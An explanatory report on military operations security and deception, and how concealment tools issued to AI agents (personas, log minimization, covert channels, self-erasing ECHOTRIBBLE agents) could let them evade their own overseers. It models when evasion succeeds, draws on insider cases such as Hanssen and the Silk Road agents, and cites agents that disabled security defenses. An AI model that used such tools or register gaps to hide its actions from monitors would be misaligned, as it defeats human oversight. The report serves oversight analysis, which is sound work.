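# Military concealment tools and the oversight of AI agents

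## Operations security, military deception and the oversight of AI agents

Operations security (OPSEC) is the process by which an armed force finds and protects the information and visible signs that an adversary could use to work out its plans. Military deception misleads an adversary's decision makers so that they act, or fail to act, in ways that benefit the friendly mission. Both practices have written doctrine, specialist officers and legal limits. In 2026 they are beginning to involve AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take many steps with software tools towards a goal, with limited human direction. An agent on a secret mission may need to hide from the enemy, but the same techniques could also hide its actions from the people it works for, who need to know what it is doing.

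### How operations security began

By the summer of 1966, American bombing in Vietnam was achieving less than its planners had expected. Troops who swept the target areas of B-52 raids found lighter enemy losses than the bombing should have caused. According to *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a once-secret history from the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, commanders assumed that North Vietnam could not read the most secure American codes and could not have enough spies to know of every operation in advance. They therefore suspected that American forces were giving themselves away, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorized a study, code-named Purple Dragon, to find out how.

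The study teams put themselves in the adversary's position and followed each operation step by step, from conception to completion, with particular attention to details that looked trivial. One likely leak in the B-52 raids was aviation paperwork. Under international rules, an aircraft passing from one air traffic control center to the next had to file a flight plan, and the receiving center then broadcast a notice to its neighbors with the altitude, the route and the times of entry and exit. In December 1966, the first month of the study, two North Vietnamese stations sent out alerts before 34 percent of B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. By April 1967, after the fixes, they were alerting before 5 percent, with less than thirty minutes' warning on average. (The count covers only the two stations that NSA had identified, so the enemy may have had other warnings.)

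The team coined the term "operations security" for its work, according to *Origin of OPSEC*. Before the war ended, the Joint Staff required US commands worldwide to run programs on the same model, and President Reagan later extended the requirement to every department and agency with a national security mission.

The effort to hide the raids from Hanoi began with a group of Americans who could see the whole operation. The teams first read the operations orders, directives and communications instructions. Their later reports went out as written, without the usual staff process at Pacific headquarters.

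### The five steps

*Joint Publication 3-13.3, Operations Security* (2012), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's guidance for all the US armed services, reduces the method to five steps that rest on three definitions. Critical information is the specific facts about friendly intentions, capabilities and activities that an adversary needs to plan and act effectively. An indicator is a detectable action, or openly available information, that an adversary can use to piece together critical information. A vulnerability exists when an adversary can obtain indicators from friendly actions and evaluate them accurately in time to base a decision on them.

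Suppose that a supply convoy is to leave a base on the 14th of the month.

1. Identify critical information. The planners list the facts that would let somebody stop the convoy, above all its date and route.
2. Analyze the threat. They ask who would want to stop it, what that adversary already knows and how he collects information. Here it is a militia with a friend at the town's food wholesaler.
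3. Analyze vulnerabilities. They compare the signs that the convoy will give off with what the militia can pick up. The base kitchen has ordered two hundred packed meals for the evening of the 13th. The friend will see the order, the militia will guess what it means, and it will have time to lay an ambush.
4. Assess the risk. For each possible countermeasure the staff weighs the cost against the harm that the militia could do. The kitchen could draw the meals from its own stores, or order the same number every week so that no single order stands out. The commander has to approve the choice, because leaving a gap open is a risk too.
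5. Apply the countermeasures. The staff then checks that the kitchen is following the plan, and watches the militia for signs that it has noticed anything.

The fourth step can end in a decision to do nothing. The Purple Dragon team considered changing the radio procedures of refueling aircraft in another bombing campaign but dropped the idea because it would have complicated refueling without reducing the enemy's warning time by much. Countermeasures can also create new indicators. For example, if a base abruptly stops buying food in town, the wholesaler can infer that something has changed there.

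AI makes it easier to piece information together. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom. In his example, an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information could identify the units most likely to be in trouble over the next sixty days, although no single document contained that assessment.

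### How deception differs

OPSEC reduces the information available to the enemy, while deception gives him false information. Planners judge a deception by what the enemy then does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-13.4*, the joint doctrine on military deception, describes a method called "see, think, do", in which planners ask whether the target sees the deceptive event, whether he concludes that what he observed is valid, and what action he will or will not take as a result.

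In the convoy example, the planners want the militia to keep its men at home on the 14th, so they have the kitchen place a second, conspicuous order for the 20th. The wholesaler's friend has to notice the order, and the militia has to take the 20th as the convoy's real date and then hold its men back. If the militia believes the false date but posts an ambush on the 14th anyway, the deception has failed.

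Planners map the path by which information reaches the decision maker, which the doctrine calls a conduit, and write a "deception story" that should read like the enemy's own intelligence estimate. Their means may be physical (troop movements, decoys), technical (radio traffic that imitates a unit) or administrative (contracts, port calls, overflight requests, the false food order). The Joint Chiefs recommend that truthful indicators far outnumber deceptive ones, because a story made mainly of fictions is hard to keep consistent.

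NATO's *AJP-3.10.2* (2023) covers operations security and military deception in one volume, under the principle "conceal the real and reveal the false". But it treats them as separate processes and warns against combining them in a way that weakens the legal and policy limits on deception. The law of armed conflict forbids perfidy, such as killing an enemy after a false surrender. *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) reports that US Marine Corps doctrine bars misleading the American public, Congress or the media. According to a footnote in *AJP-3.10.2*, the decision maker targeted for deception may be a person or an artificial intelligence. Planners therefore already have to consider how to mislead machines that evaluate evidence, and some of the systems that monitor AI agents are such machines.

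Deception can also fool the side that practices it. The Joint Chiefs tell commands to identify and isolate the information a deception generates, so that a commander does not reach wrong conclusions because his staff mistook the deception for fact. Few people know of a given plan, but the friendly side keeps track of what is true. A designated officer oversees a command's whole deception program, and planners who use computer networks for a deception must make sure that someone tracks and records it.

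OPSEC and deception, together with neighboring intelligence and security practice, supply a fairly small kit of tools:

- A persona is an invented or borrowed identity, with accounts and a history, that an operator uses online for a mission.
- Managed attribution controls what outsiders can infer about who is behind online activity.
- Emissions control (EMCON) limits radio, radar and other transmissions so that a force is harder to find.
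- Log minimization keeps records few or short-lived, so that an adversary who obtains them learns little.
- A covert channel carries messages in such a way that outsiders do not notice any communication at all.
- A compartment restricts knowledge of a plan to approved people, with the special access program as a particularly strict US form.
- A cover story gives observers a plausible false explanation for activity that they can see.

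### AI agents in military use

An AI agent receives a goal and works toward it in steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The agent carries out each step with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, then uses the result to choose the next step. It may continue for hours, and the person who set the goal usually sees a summary of the work.

Most publicly known military uses of AI in 2026 are office and network work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide portal, at the end of August. The Pentagon's technology chief has claimed that the number of staff using commercial AI tools there rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. The figure comes from a speech reported in *Pentagon boasts of using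 AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), and this report has no independent count to confirm it. The portal's users also build agents. In July a task force taught Pacific Fleet sailors in Hawaii to make their own, according to DefenseScoop, a defense-technology news site. An agent built in a tent alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk.

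Army Cyber Command has gone further with Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build agents and train each one for a defined work role, as its commander explained in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. By October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks, with agents as network analysts and analytic support, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). In April, the Army had already worked through a fictional Indo-Pacific crisis with executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other firms to see how agents might help fend off continuous cyberattacks (participants listed in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026).

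Other projects are more directly involved in combat or secrecy. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes an agent system for targeting and concerns about how such software is governed. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents to help small units make decisions when they have lost contact with command, according to AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*. AiF is a Russian newspaper summarizing a US audit report, so the details deserve some caution. Lawrence and Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that the Pentagon launched a pilot in October in which AI will help manage the handling of sensitive information and its classification, which determines who may see it, including which overseers.

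The closest public example of AI agents combined with concealment tools is ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command program that The Intercept found in documents for contractors. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the Army wants agents that enter an adversary's network, find targets, copy themselves onto nearby devices and then erase themselves, ideally before the victim notices. The agents should report back to the Army as little as possible and hide any outside transmission they must make. According to the project page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Operators can set triggers at the start that fix what the agent attacks and where. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* reports that the program is in early prototyping, with an online event to assess proposals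 in the second week of October. It is unclear whether a working tool exists.

Sparse reports and self-erasure make sense against a defender who is hunting for intruders, but they also reduce what the Army can learn about where its own agent went. Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security firm Abundant, asked what path such an agent would take to its target, and whether it might bring down an American water utility on the way because the adversary had set up there. Answering those questions afterward would require the kind of record the agent would avoid leaving, though a good design might keep a fuller record out of the enemy's reach. Army Cyber Command did not respond to The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage.

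### Who oversees an agent, and what they need to see

A friendly monitor is any person, office or system on an AI agent's own side that has a right to see what the agent does. An oversight channel is a route by which a monitor receives information about the agent or sends it orders. A military AI agent in the United States has several monitors with different needs.

An AI agent's first overseers are its operator and commander. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that his staff meets daily to decide which risks a human should answer for and which an agent can. For now, he said, "humans are all responsible for risk." An officer with that responsibility has to know what the agent is doing and what it plans to do next, in time to stop it. If the agent is running a deception, the officer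 also needs to know which parts of the operational picture are false.

Technical monitoring, the staff and software that watch the agent's commands, network traffic and file changes, needs a complete record that the agent cannot edit. The Army's solicitation for IRON, a system of cyber agents that has to tell real threats from false alarms, requires a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action, DefenseScoop reported. But the Army wants as little reporting as possible from ECHOTRIBBLE, which is mainly for attack, where a long record is a danger if the enemy finds it.

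Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct from inside a department, and outside auditors review events months or years after they happen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sent its April 2026 report on AI purchases, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, to the members who had requested it. Auditors don't need a live feed, but they do need to know that a program exists, and they need surviving records and clearance to read them.

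Legislators rarely look at raw logs. They rely on the Pentagon's reports and briefings, so the accuracy of these matters more to them than anything an agent stores. The Pentagon now uses AI to draft reports that Congress requires by law, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*.

The model's developer is the least familiar overseer. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model inside the agent and knows from testing how it behaves, but to catch a problem that appears only in military use, it would need information about the model's behavior there. On classified networks, the government controls how much of that information the developer receives. The developer supplying the model can also change. In September, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised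 to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The same officials described early deployments of frontier models with military tuning. A company's safety tests may be a poor guide to a version of its model that someone else has since tuned.

### An overseer is also an observer

Armed forces build concealment tools to defeat an observer. The Joint Chiefs define a vulnerability as a condition in which an adversary can obtain signs of what a force is doing and evaluate them accurately in time to act. With "supervisor" in place of "adversary" and "agent" in place of "force", the definition fairly describes effective supervision. OPSEC countermeasures are meant to prevent one or more of these steps. Radio silence and short logs keep signs from reaching the observer, and a cover story leads the observer to misread the signs that do get through.

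Human forces rely mostly on people to keep their own side informed while they conceal things from the enemy. The officer who invents a cover story also briefs the commander, somebody keeps a file on the deception, and a pilot who kept radio silence reports after returning. An AI agent has none of this unless its designers and commanders provide it. That is hard to do for some of the tools. Deleting a log hides it from the auditor as well as the enemy, whereas a persona can fool a target while the operator still knows exactly who is behind it. The question is whether an agent can use such tools against an enemy without becoming able to use them against its own side, and how its monitors could tell if it had.

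As of early November 2026, there is no publicly known case of a fielded military AI agent using concealment tools issued by its own side against the people who oversee it, and general news coverage in October and November does not appear to contain a new one. The nearest incidents are different in kind. Help Net Security notes that agents with no instruction to attack anything recently breached the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face and broke into Australian government computers. The lack of a known military case is only mildly reassuring, because the programs most likely to produce one are secret and an agent that successfully hid its actions would leave its overseers little evidence to report.

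## Why ready-made concealment tools can make evasion cheaper

An AI agent without concealment tools must acquire them before it can hide something from its supervisors, and a friendly monitor could notice each acquisition. An agent equipped for secret work already has them, so it can skip this step. When it uses a tool against its own side, the activity looks much like its ordinary job.

Suppose an agent assigned to follow a militia's online conversations starts copying material to a place its supervisors cannot see. Without issued tools, it would have to arrange an account under another name, storage outside the military network, a connection to that storage and an innocent explanation for the traffic. An audit might find the new account, and a network analyst might ask about the connection. But if the agent's unit has already supplied all four for the mission, the audit finds nothing new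 and the analyst expects the traffic.

Civilian security researchers describe a similar problem. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a compromised or misdirected agent with valid credentials can alter records or take data out of a system in ways that appear legitimate. It also reports that attackers used HexStrike-AI, a platform built for finding weaknesses in one's own systems, to scan thousands of internet addresses in parallel. These attackers were human outsiders, but they too avoided the work of building a tool.

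### The arithmetic

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the skipped stage could matter. Suppose monitors have a 0.2 chance of noticing each of the four acquisitions. The agent then gets past all four with probability 0.8^4, or about 0.41. Monitors have a 0.3 chance of noticing when the agent uses what it has acquired, so the whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.41 × 0.7, or about 29 percent.

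An agent with issued tools runs only the risk at use. If that risk is still 0.3, it succeeds 70 percent of the time.

The result reverses if the unit that issues the tools keeps good track of them. A unit that registers every persona, server and channel knows where to look for misuse, but it would have to discover a tool the agent made itself. If the unit has more than about a 71 percent chance of noticing misuse of its own tools, the agent's chance of success with them falls below about 29 percent, and the agent would do better to make its own.

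In general, let *n* be the number of acquisitions, *q* the chance that monitors notice each one, *r* the chance that they notice the use of self-made tools, and *s* the chance that they notice the misuse of issued tools. Issued tools help the evader when

1 − s > (1 − q)^n × (1 − r)

The left side is the chance of success with issued tools, and the right side is the chance with self-made ones. The table fixes the number of acquisitions at four and *r* at 0.3, and varies how well the monitors watch for acquisitions.

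| Chance of noticing each acquisition (*q*) | Success with self-made tools | Value of *s* above which issued tools are worse for the evader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 57% | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 29% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.96 |

Issuing concealment tools carelessly therefore does the most harm in an organization that is good at catching agents when they try to acquire such tools. Its monitors would have stopped most attempts at that stage, but an agent that has been issued the tools can skip it. An organization that never notices acquisitions is no worse off, although it was badly protected to begin with.

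The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful.

This calculation treats the risks as independent, so getting past one check doesn't change the chance of getting past the next. In practice, the same tired staff may do all the checking. Suppose that half the time the monitors are too busy to notice any acquisition, and the other half they notice each one with probability 0.4. The average chance of noticing an acquisition is still 0.2, but the agent now gets past all four checks with probability 0.56. If the risk of being caught using the tools stays the same, self-made tools succeed about 40 percent of the time, and the issuer needs an *s* of only about 0.60 to make issued tools the worse choice. Dependence can also work against the agent if one odd event makes the monitors look harder at the next.

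The jump from 29 to 70 percent also depends on the assumption that issued and self-made tools are equally good, which may be wrong. An armed force can give a persona years of history that a newly improvised account would lack, so monitors might find an issued persona harder to spot unless they have it on a list.

"Noticing" here has to include acting on what is seen, so a monitor who sees a strange account and lets it pass counts as having missed it.

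The agent in the example uses its tools once. Repeated use makes issued tools less attractive, because an agent acquires a tool once but risks being caught each time it uses it. If it has to get away with four separate uses, issued tools become the worse choice once *s* exceeds 0.44 per use, compared with 0.71 for a single use. A register that is too weak to catch a single misuse reliably can still be a good defense against repeated misuse.

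### What insider cases add

Organizations have long had to deal with insiders, the security researchers' term for people who can do harm because of the access their employer gave them. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) collects eleven definitions of the word, most of which describe a person. The computer scientist Matt Bishop's definition fits an AI agent better, because it covers any "trusted entity that is given the power to violate one or more rules". A concealment permission gives an agent such a power by authorizing it to hide something from a stated audience or misrepresent it to them. For example, an agent that is ordinarily forbidden to misrepresent who it is may do so for the mission.

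Criminologists traditionally ask whether a suspect had the means, the motive and the opportunity. The UK's National Protective Security Authority, which advises organizations on physical and personnel security, similarly says in its *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* that a deliberate insider event requires capability, motivation and opportunity. It defines opportunity as access together with a reasonable expectation of success. *Toward an Insider Threat Education Platform* (2024), a literature review, reports the related view that reducing any one of these three factors makes an attack less likely or less harmful.

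Issuing concealment tools to an agent worsens two of these factors. It gives the agent the means to evade oversight, and it raises the agent's expectation of success unless the issuer watches closely. It need not affect motive, and the calculation above covers only the chance that an attempt succeeds, not the chance that an agent makes one. An agent that never tries to evade its supervisors poses no danger in this respect, however many personas it holds. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, finds only limited research on whether military work itself makes such attempts more likely.

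The best evidence on how people acquire the means to commit sabotage comes from a study of insider computer crimes by the CERT Program at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Secret Service. Insiders had planned 62 percent of the 49 sabotage cases in advance, PropertyCasualty360 (2005) reported. Nearly two-thirds of the saboteurs had broken into accounts, secretly created new ones or used shared ones, which shows that the acquisition stage exists, at least for people.

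One case in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) looks a lot like the invented example. A manufacturer promoted a network engineer to manager, then found that his professional certificate was false and dismissed him. He had apparently already set up remote-access accounts in the names of his supervisor, the chief financial officer and a vice president, without their knowledge. Two weeks after his dismissal, he used the accounts to delete crucial files. The company had several chances to stop him. Security staff caught him trying to log in on the day he left, and coworkers heard him brag about the secret ways in he had built. The consultants hired to cut off his access missed one server.

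Some of CERT's other figures seem to weaken the argument that ready-made tools make evasion easier. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, examined 30 of the sabotage cases in more detail. In 87 percent, the organization failed to detect technical steps the insider took before the attack, and in 75 percent, the insider created ways into the system that the organization did not know about. If organizations miss most preparations, an insider gains little by skipping them.

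But every one of these cases ended in sabotage. The sample would leave out an employee who was fired after his secret account was discovered in the first week, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how likely preparations are to be noticed in general. Moore and colleagues warn against generalizing from their cases to a larger population. Still, the cases give reason to worry that supervisors and coworkers may notice warning signs without acting in time, since 97 percent of the saboteurs had already drawn their attention for concerning behavior.

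Band and colleagues compared the 30 saboteurs with nine spies. The saboteurs tended to use access routes that management had forgotten or never known about, while the spies mostly used access that their employers had given them. Brian Regan, a former Air Force intelligence analyst working for a contractor, took the coordinates of missile sites in Iraq and China from a classified database that he had permission to use, though he did not need the information. Spies like him made few preparations that anyone could detect. The warning signs typically appeared during the espionage itself, so there was often no chance to catch the spy before the first theft.

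The espionage also tended to last longer than the sabotage, as one would expect if legitimate access is harder to tell from misuse. But a spy wants to carry on for years, while a saboteur usually wants to do visible damage once, so the two would differ in duration even with identical access. The sample of nine spies is also small and includes only people who were eventually caught.

### Agents that improvise

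One objection is that a capable agent does not need issued tools because it can make its own. NPSA similarly says that a person with a very strong motive may look for new capabilities or create opportunities. There is evidence that AI agents can do this too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, cites work in which agents on harmless tasks responded to obstacles by exploiting vulnerabilities, disabling security defenses and bypassing software meant to stop data from leaving. The breaches at Hugging Face and in Australian government computers are further evidence.

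The objection is right that the advantage of issued tools shrinks as agents get better at improvising, because they are likely to leave fewer traces. In the table, cutting the chance of noticing each acquisition from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the success rate of self-made tools from 29 to 57 percent. Issued tools still succeed 70 percent of the time if nobody tracks them, but the gap is much smaller. Withholding a persona would provide little protection if the agent could create a convincing one in an afternoon.

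Even so, to improvise a tool, an agent must first do something its mission doesn't require. If it has no permission to open accounts, a new account is a clear warning, however skillfully the agent opened it, but that warning is lost if opening accounts is part of its job. Skill also matters less on a closed network, where there may be no outside service to sign up for. It matters more as commanders relax such limits, and CNAS expects growing pressure to relax them because a more capable system is more useful with wider access to data and the internet.

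An agent can also start from an issued tool and improvise the rest, so issued and improvised tools are not strict alternatives. If the mission supplies a persona and an outside server, the agent in the opening example has to acquire only two things instead of four. With the original invented numbers, its chance of success is then 0.8² × 0.7, or about 45 percent, compared with 29 percent if it improvises everything and 70 percent if everything is issued. Issuing even part of the kit can therefore help an agent that would otherwise have to improvise all of it.

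### Tools that the issuer has lost track of

The other objection is that issued tools are the worst choice for an evader because their owner knows about them. A sensible agent with something to hide would avoid a persona whose password is in its commander's files. This is correct whenever *s* is high enough, which is why issuing tools does not have to be dangerous. But the owner has to know more than that a tool exists.

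An organization can lose track of access that it granted. Moore and colleagues describe a manager who gives a software developer the administrator password during a busy period, without anyone recording it. Once the manager forgets or resigns, the developer has a way into the system that the organization no longer knows about. This is the best situation for an evader, because the developer did nothing secret that someone could have noticed, and there is no record of the access to check.

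A mostly complete register may not help much. Suppose the issuer notices misuse of a registered tool with probability 0.9 and misuse of a forgotten one with probability 0.3. If the agent chose tools at random, a register covering 70 percent of them would bring the average chance of detection to 0.72, just enough to make issued tools a bad choice. But an agent that wants to stay hidden, and can tell which tool has dropped off the list, will use that one and succeed 70 percent of the time. Moore and colleagues expect something similar of cautious human insiders, who may attack only through routes that the organization does not know about. They add that an insider may not know which routes those are. Keeping the register hidden from an agent would likewise make its choice harder. An agent that can edit the register is a bigger problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of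 Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which tests its method on a fictional robotics company worried that its coding agent might scheme against it, lists attacks on the safety machinery itself among the possible routes to harm.

The owner can also keep perfect records and never read them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow for more than 15 years. He often searched the FBI's case system for his own name and the addresses of his drop sites to find out whether anyone suspected him. The system logged every search, but according to Band and colleagues, nobody reviewed the logs until suspicion fell on him. The system also had stronger protections for very sensitive cases, but few agents used them because they were too complicated. The FBI could have had a high *s* with the tools it already had, but in practice its *s* was close to zero.

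Band and colleagues call one cause of this the trust trap. An organization that trusts its people monitors them less, so it finds fewer problems, concludes that there are few to find, and trusts them more. An agent that has completed a series of secret missions with no reported problems would put its commander in the same position, and its record would look the same whether it had behaved well or nobody had checked.

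Even if somebody reads the records, that person still has to recognize misuse, which is harder than seeing use. *The CERT® Guide to Insider Threats* notes that insiders get past security measures "through legitimate means every day". If an issuer sees 90 percent of what an agent does with its tools, its staff must recognize about four in five of the misuses they see to reach 0.71 overall. They could do so by treating every secret message as suspicious, but they would then spend most of their time investigating legitimate mission activity, because a single alarm is weaker evidence of misuse when concealment is routine.

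Some of what an agent receives, such as a skill, cannot be listed on a register. A unit also cannot take back a skill as easily as it can close an account or shut down a server. CNAS points out that national security work will require models to keep secrets and deceive in authorized settings without carrying that behavior into others. If a developer trains a model to be good at deception for this purpose, every copy of that model has the skill, including copies that have been issued no personas. The training would also make the agent better at improvising its own concealment tools, which would narrow the gap between those tools and the ones it is issued.

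A register is least useful for a self-erasing agent like ECHOTRIBBLE. The Army would know exactly which tools it had built into the agent, but to notice their misuse it would also need to learn what the agent did in an enemy network, and the specification is meant to minimize that information.

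## Online cover identities operated by AI agents

A persona ought to be one of the easier concealment tools to keep on a register, because somebody has to set up every part of it, including the accounts, passwords, photographs and history of posts. Managed attribution covers the parts that an outsider could trace. A persona who claims to live in a foreign port cannot connect from a US Army network or pay with a government card, so the operator also needs a connection, a device and a means of payment that lead an investigator to the invented person or to nobody.

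The operator's own side must still be able to trace a cover identity's activity back to the agent. Suppose an agent assigned to watch a militia's online conversations poses as a spare-parts dealer on a truckers' forum. Its monitors cannot pick out the dealer by reading the forum, because the unit designed him to withstand that kind of inspection. They can identify him only from their own files. If the agent opens another account as the dealer's cousin and nobody records it, the monitors have no better way than the militia to tell that the agent runs it.

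### What US forces have built and what they have asked for

Newsweek estimated in 2021 that about 60,000 people worked in "signature reduction", which means limiting the traces that link military personnel and their activities to the armed forces. The estimate includes people who work under cover in person as well as online.

In August 2022, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, published "Unheard Voice", a study of influence operations linked to the Pentagon. Twitter and Meta had removed well over 100 of the accounts. DiResta, who helped write the study, looks back on it in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026). The operators used AI-generated profile photos, front media outlets and coordinated tweeting, but almost nobody engaged with the results. A month after the study, when outsiders had already exposed the accounts, the Washington Post reported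 that Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, had told military commands to review their online influence work. One concern was that fake personas could damage American credibility even when they spread true information.

Senior approval does not guarantee good judgment either. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the military had used fake accounts to undermine confidence in a Chinese Covid vaccine abroad. The general in charge of special operations in the Pacific had pressed his bosses in Washington to back the campaign, so they apparently knew about it.

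Special operations forces have since asked industry for much more capable tools. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) describes a 76-page wish list from Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs some of the most secret US missions. The list included online personas that troops would use to gather information from public forums. Each persona was to look like a unique person who does not exist, and to have several facial expressions, photographs good enough for a government identity card, and selfie videos with matching fake backgrounds. JSOC wanted the result to be "undetectable by social media algorithms". If they succeeded, a friendly monitor using the platforms' detection methods would miss the personas too.

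In a 2025 document described in The Intercept's *Pentagon Document*, Special Operations Command said it wanted AI agents "with specialized roles" to increase the scale of its influence operations. The agents would scan online discussion, reply to posts and "suppress dissenting arguments", because the discussion moves too fast for military personnel to keep up. A spokesman, Dan Lessard, said the Pentagon's rules require human oversight and decision-making and that these operations do not target the American public. His answer leaves open whether a person would approve each message, each persona or only the campaign as a whole.

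The same document asked for a program that could get into the profiles, networks and systems of people who try to discredit the command's messages, and then use what it found to influence them. American researchers were among those who discredited the accounts in 2022. An agent that took such an instruction literally could treat a researcher, a reporter or a congressional investigator as an opponent. US law and Pentagon policy generally prohibit aiming military propaganda at Americans, but an agent applying that rule might not know an anonymous critic's nationality.

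Both documents are requests, so they are good evidence of what the commands wanted but not that a company delivered it. Accounts of foreign programs also mix claims with working systems. According to New York Times reporting cited by The Intercept, the Chinese company GoLaxy privately claims it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government, and has run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. OpenAI found in 2024 that Iranian, Chinese and Russian groups were using its tools for covert influence, none with much success. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called Russia's automated program "not very good". Models have improved a great deal since then, so these judgments are a weak guide to what a state could do in late 2026.

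Pentagon contractors appear to have moved some of their work from fake people to advertising. DiResta found seven linked news sites that seem to reach their readers through paid promotion. Their accounts on the social network X have a combined 67 million views. One Spanish-language account received more than 56 million of those, while its English counterpart, which posted similar material, received 2,426. Google's public ad archive lists General Dynamics Information Technology, a contractor that ran earlier sites of this kind, as the advertiser for all seven. DiResta cautions that the advertisements do not prove who commanded or edited the sites, and she leaves open whether the 2022 review caused the shift to advertising.

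An auditor can look up who paid for an advertisement, whereas a fake account is supposed to hide its owner. But advertising cannot replace every persona, because operators can use it to send people a message but not to join a truckers' forum and follow the discussion, which is closer to the use that JSOC described.

### The Silk Road agents

American law enforcement provides an unusually detailed case of people using undercover access against their own agencies. The Silk Road was an online black market, mostly for drugs, where customers paid in the digital currency bitcoin. Ross Ulbricht ran it under the name Dread Pirate Roberts. In 2012 and 2013, a task force in Baltimore was trying to identify him. Carl Force of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) was its lead undercover agent, and Shaun Bridges of the Secret Service was its computer expert. Both men stole bitcoin that the investigation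 had given them access to.

Force pleaded guilty to extortion, money laundering and obstruction and received 78 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Silk Road Task Force Agent Sentenced To 78 Months In Prison*. Bridges received 71 months for one theft and later another 24 months for a second. Much of the detail comes from *Criminal Complaint* (Gambaryan, 2015), a federal tax investigator's sworn statement supporting the original charges. Both men later admitted the main events, though not necessarily every detail.

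The case is a useful guide to how a persona should be managed. At each stage, from approval to retirement, the agencies could see some things but could no longer see others when Force or Bridges took over a job that someone else should have done.

### Approving a persona

In the militia example, a commander would approve the spare-parts dealer persona, with a stated target, purpose and end date, before the agent used it. The commander would then know about the persona and could reject a bad idea. If the agent approves its own personas, the commander learns about them only after they are used, or never.

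Force had approval for one identity, a supposed drug smuggler called Nob, which his superiors and the prosecutor knew about. In April 2013, according to Gambaryan, Force opened another account as "Death From Above" and demanded $250,000 from Ulbricht to keep Ulbricht's identity from the police. Ulbricht did not pay, apparently because Force had named the wrong man. In August, Force wrote to Ulbricht as "French Maid" and offered inside information about the investigation. He signed the first message "Carl", then wrote again four hours later to say that the name was Carla Sophia. Ulbricht paid him about $100,000 in bitcoin.

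Approving the Nob persona did not let the DEA see Force's other two. Force already had the software, the contact and the experience, so each further persona took him very little effort. An AI agent with general permission to open accounts would be in the same position, and it could create many more personas in an afternoon.

When the payments company Venmo blocked his personal account, Force sent it an official subpoena that he had stamped with his acting supervisor's signature. The supervisor told investigators that he had neither reviewed nor signed it. A commander's digital signature offers no more protection than that stamp did if the AI agent that drafts the requests can also apply the signature.

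### Accounts, keys and records

Whoever opens an account normally controls its password and recovery options. If a technical office opens the dealer's accounts and lends them to the agent, the office can read the dealer's messages and lock the agent out. If the agent opens them, the unit has to ask for access from either the agent or the platform, whose staff believe the dealer is a real seller of spare parts.

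Force and Ulbricht used PGP, an encryption program that lets only the holder of a private key read a message. Force alone held the key to Nob's messages. The prosecutor repeatedly asked him for all of them in readable form, but he handed over fewer as time went on. In August 2013, Ulbricht mentioned a payment in an unencrypted message, and Force replied within about two hours under the subject line "use PGP!"

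The encryption helped Nob's cover as well as the theft, because a careful smuggler would encrypt his messages. Gambaryan grants that it may have made Nob more credible, but he points out that Force should still have filed readable copies. Ulbricht couldn't see the DEA's files, so the copies wouldn't have made Nob any less convincing. Keeping the number of key holders small reduces the risk of a leak, but if the operator is the only holder, his agency can read only what he chooses to show it.

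The payment was for information from "Kevin", a corrupt official whom Force had invented as part of Nob's story. Force described Kevin in an official report dated August 1 and noted that Ulbricht had made no payment. On August 4, Ulbricht sent 525 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000. Force never corrected the report, and the bitcoin ended up in his personal account. He had also left out the address he gave Ulbricht for the payment, which a colleague could have used to check whether the money had arrived. The US Department of Justice announced that Force admitted in his guilty plea to falsifying official reports.

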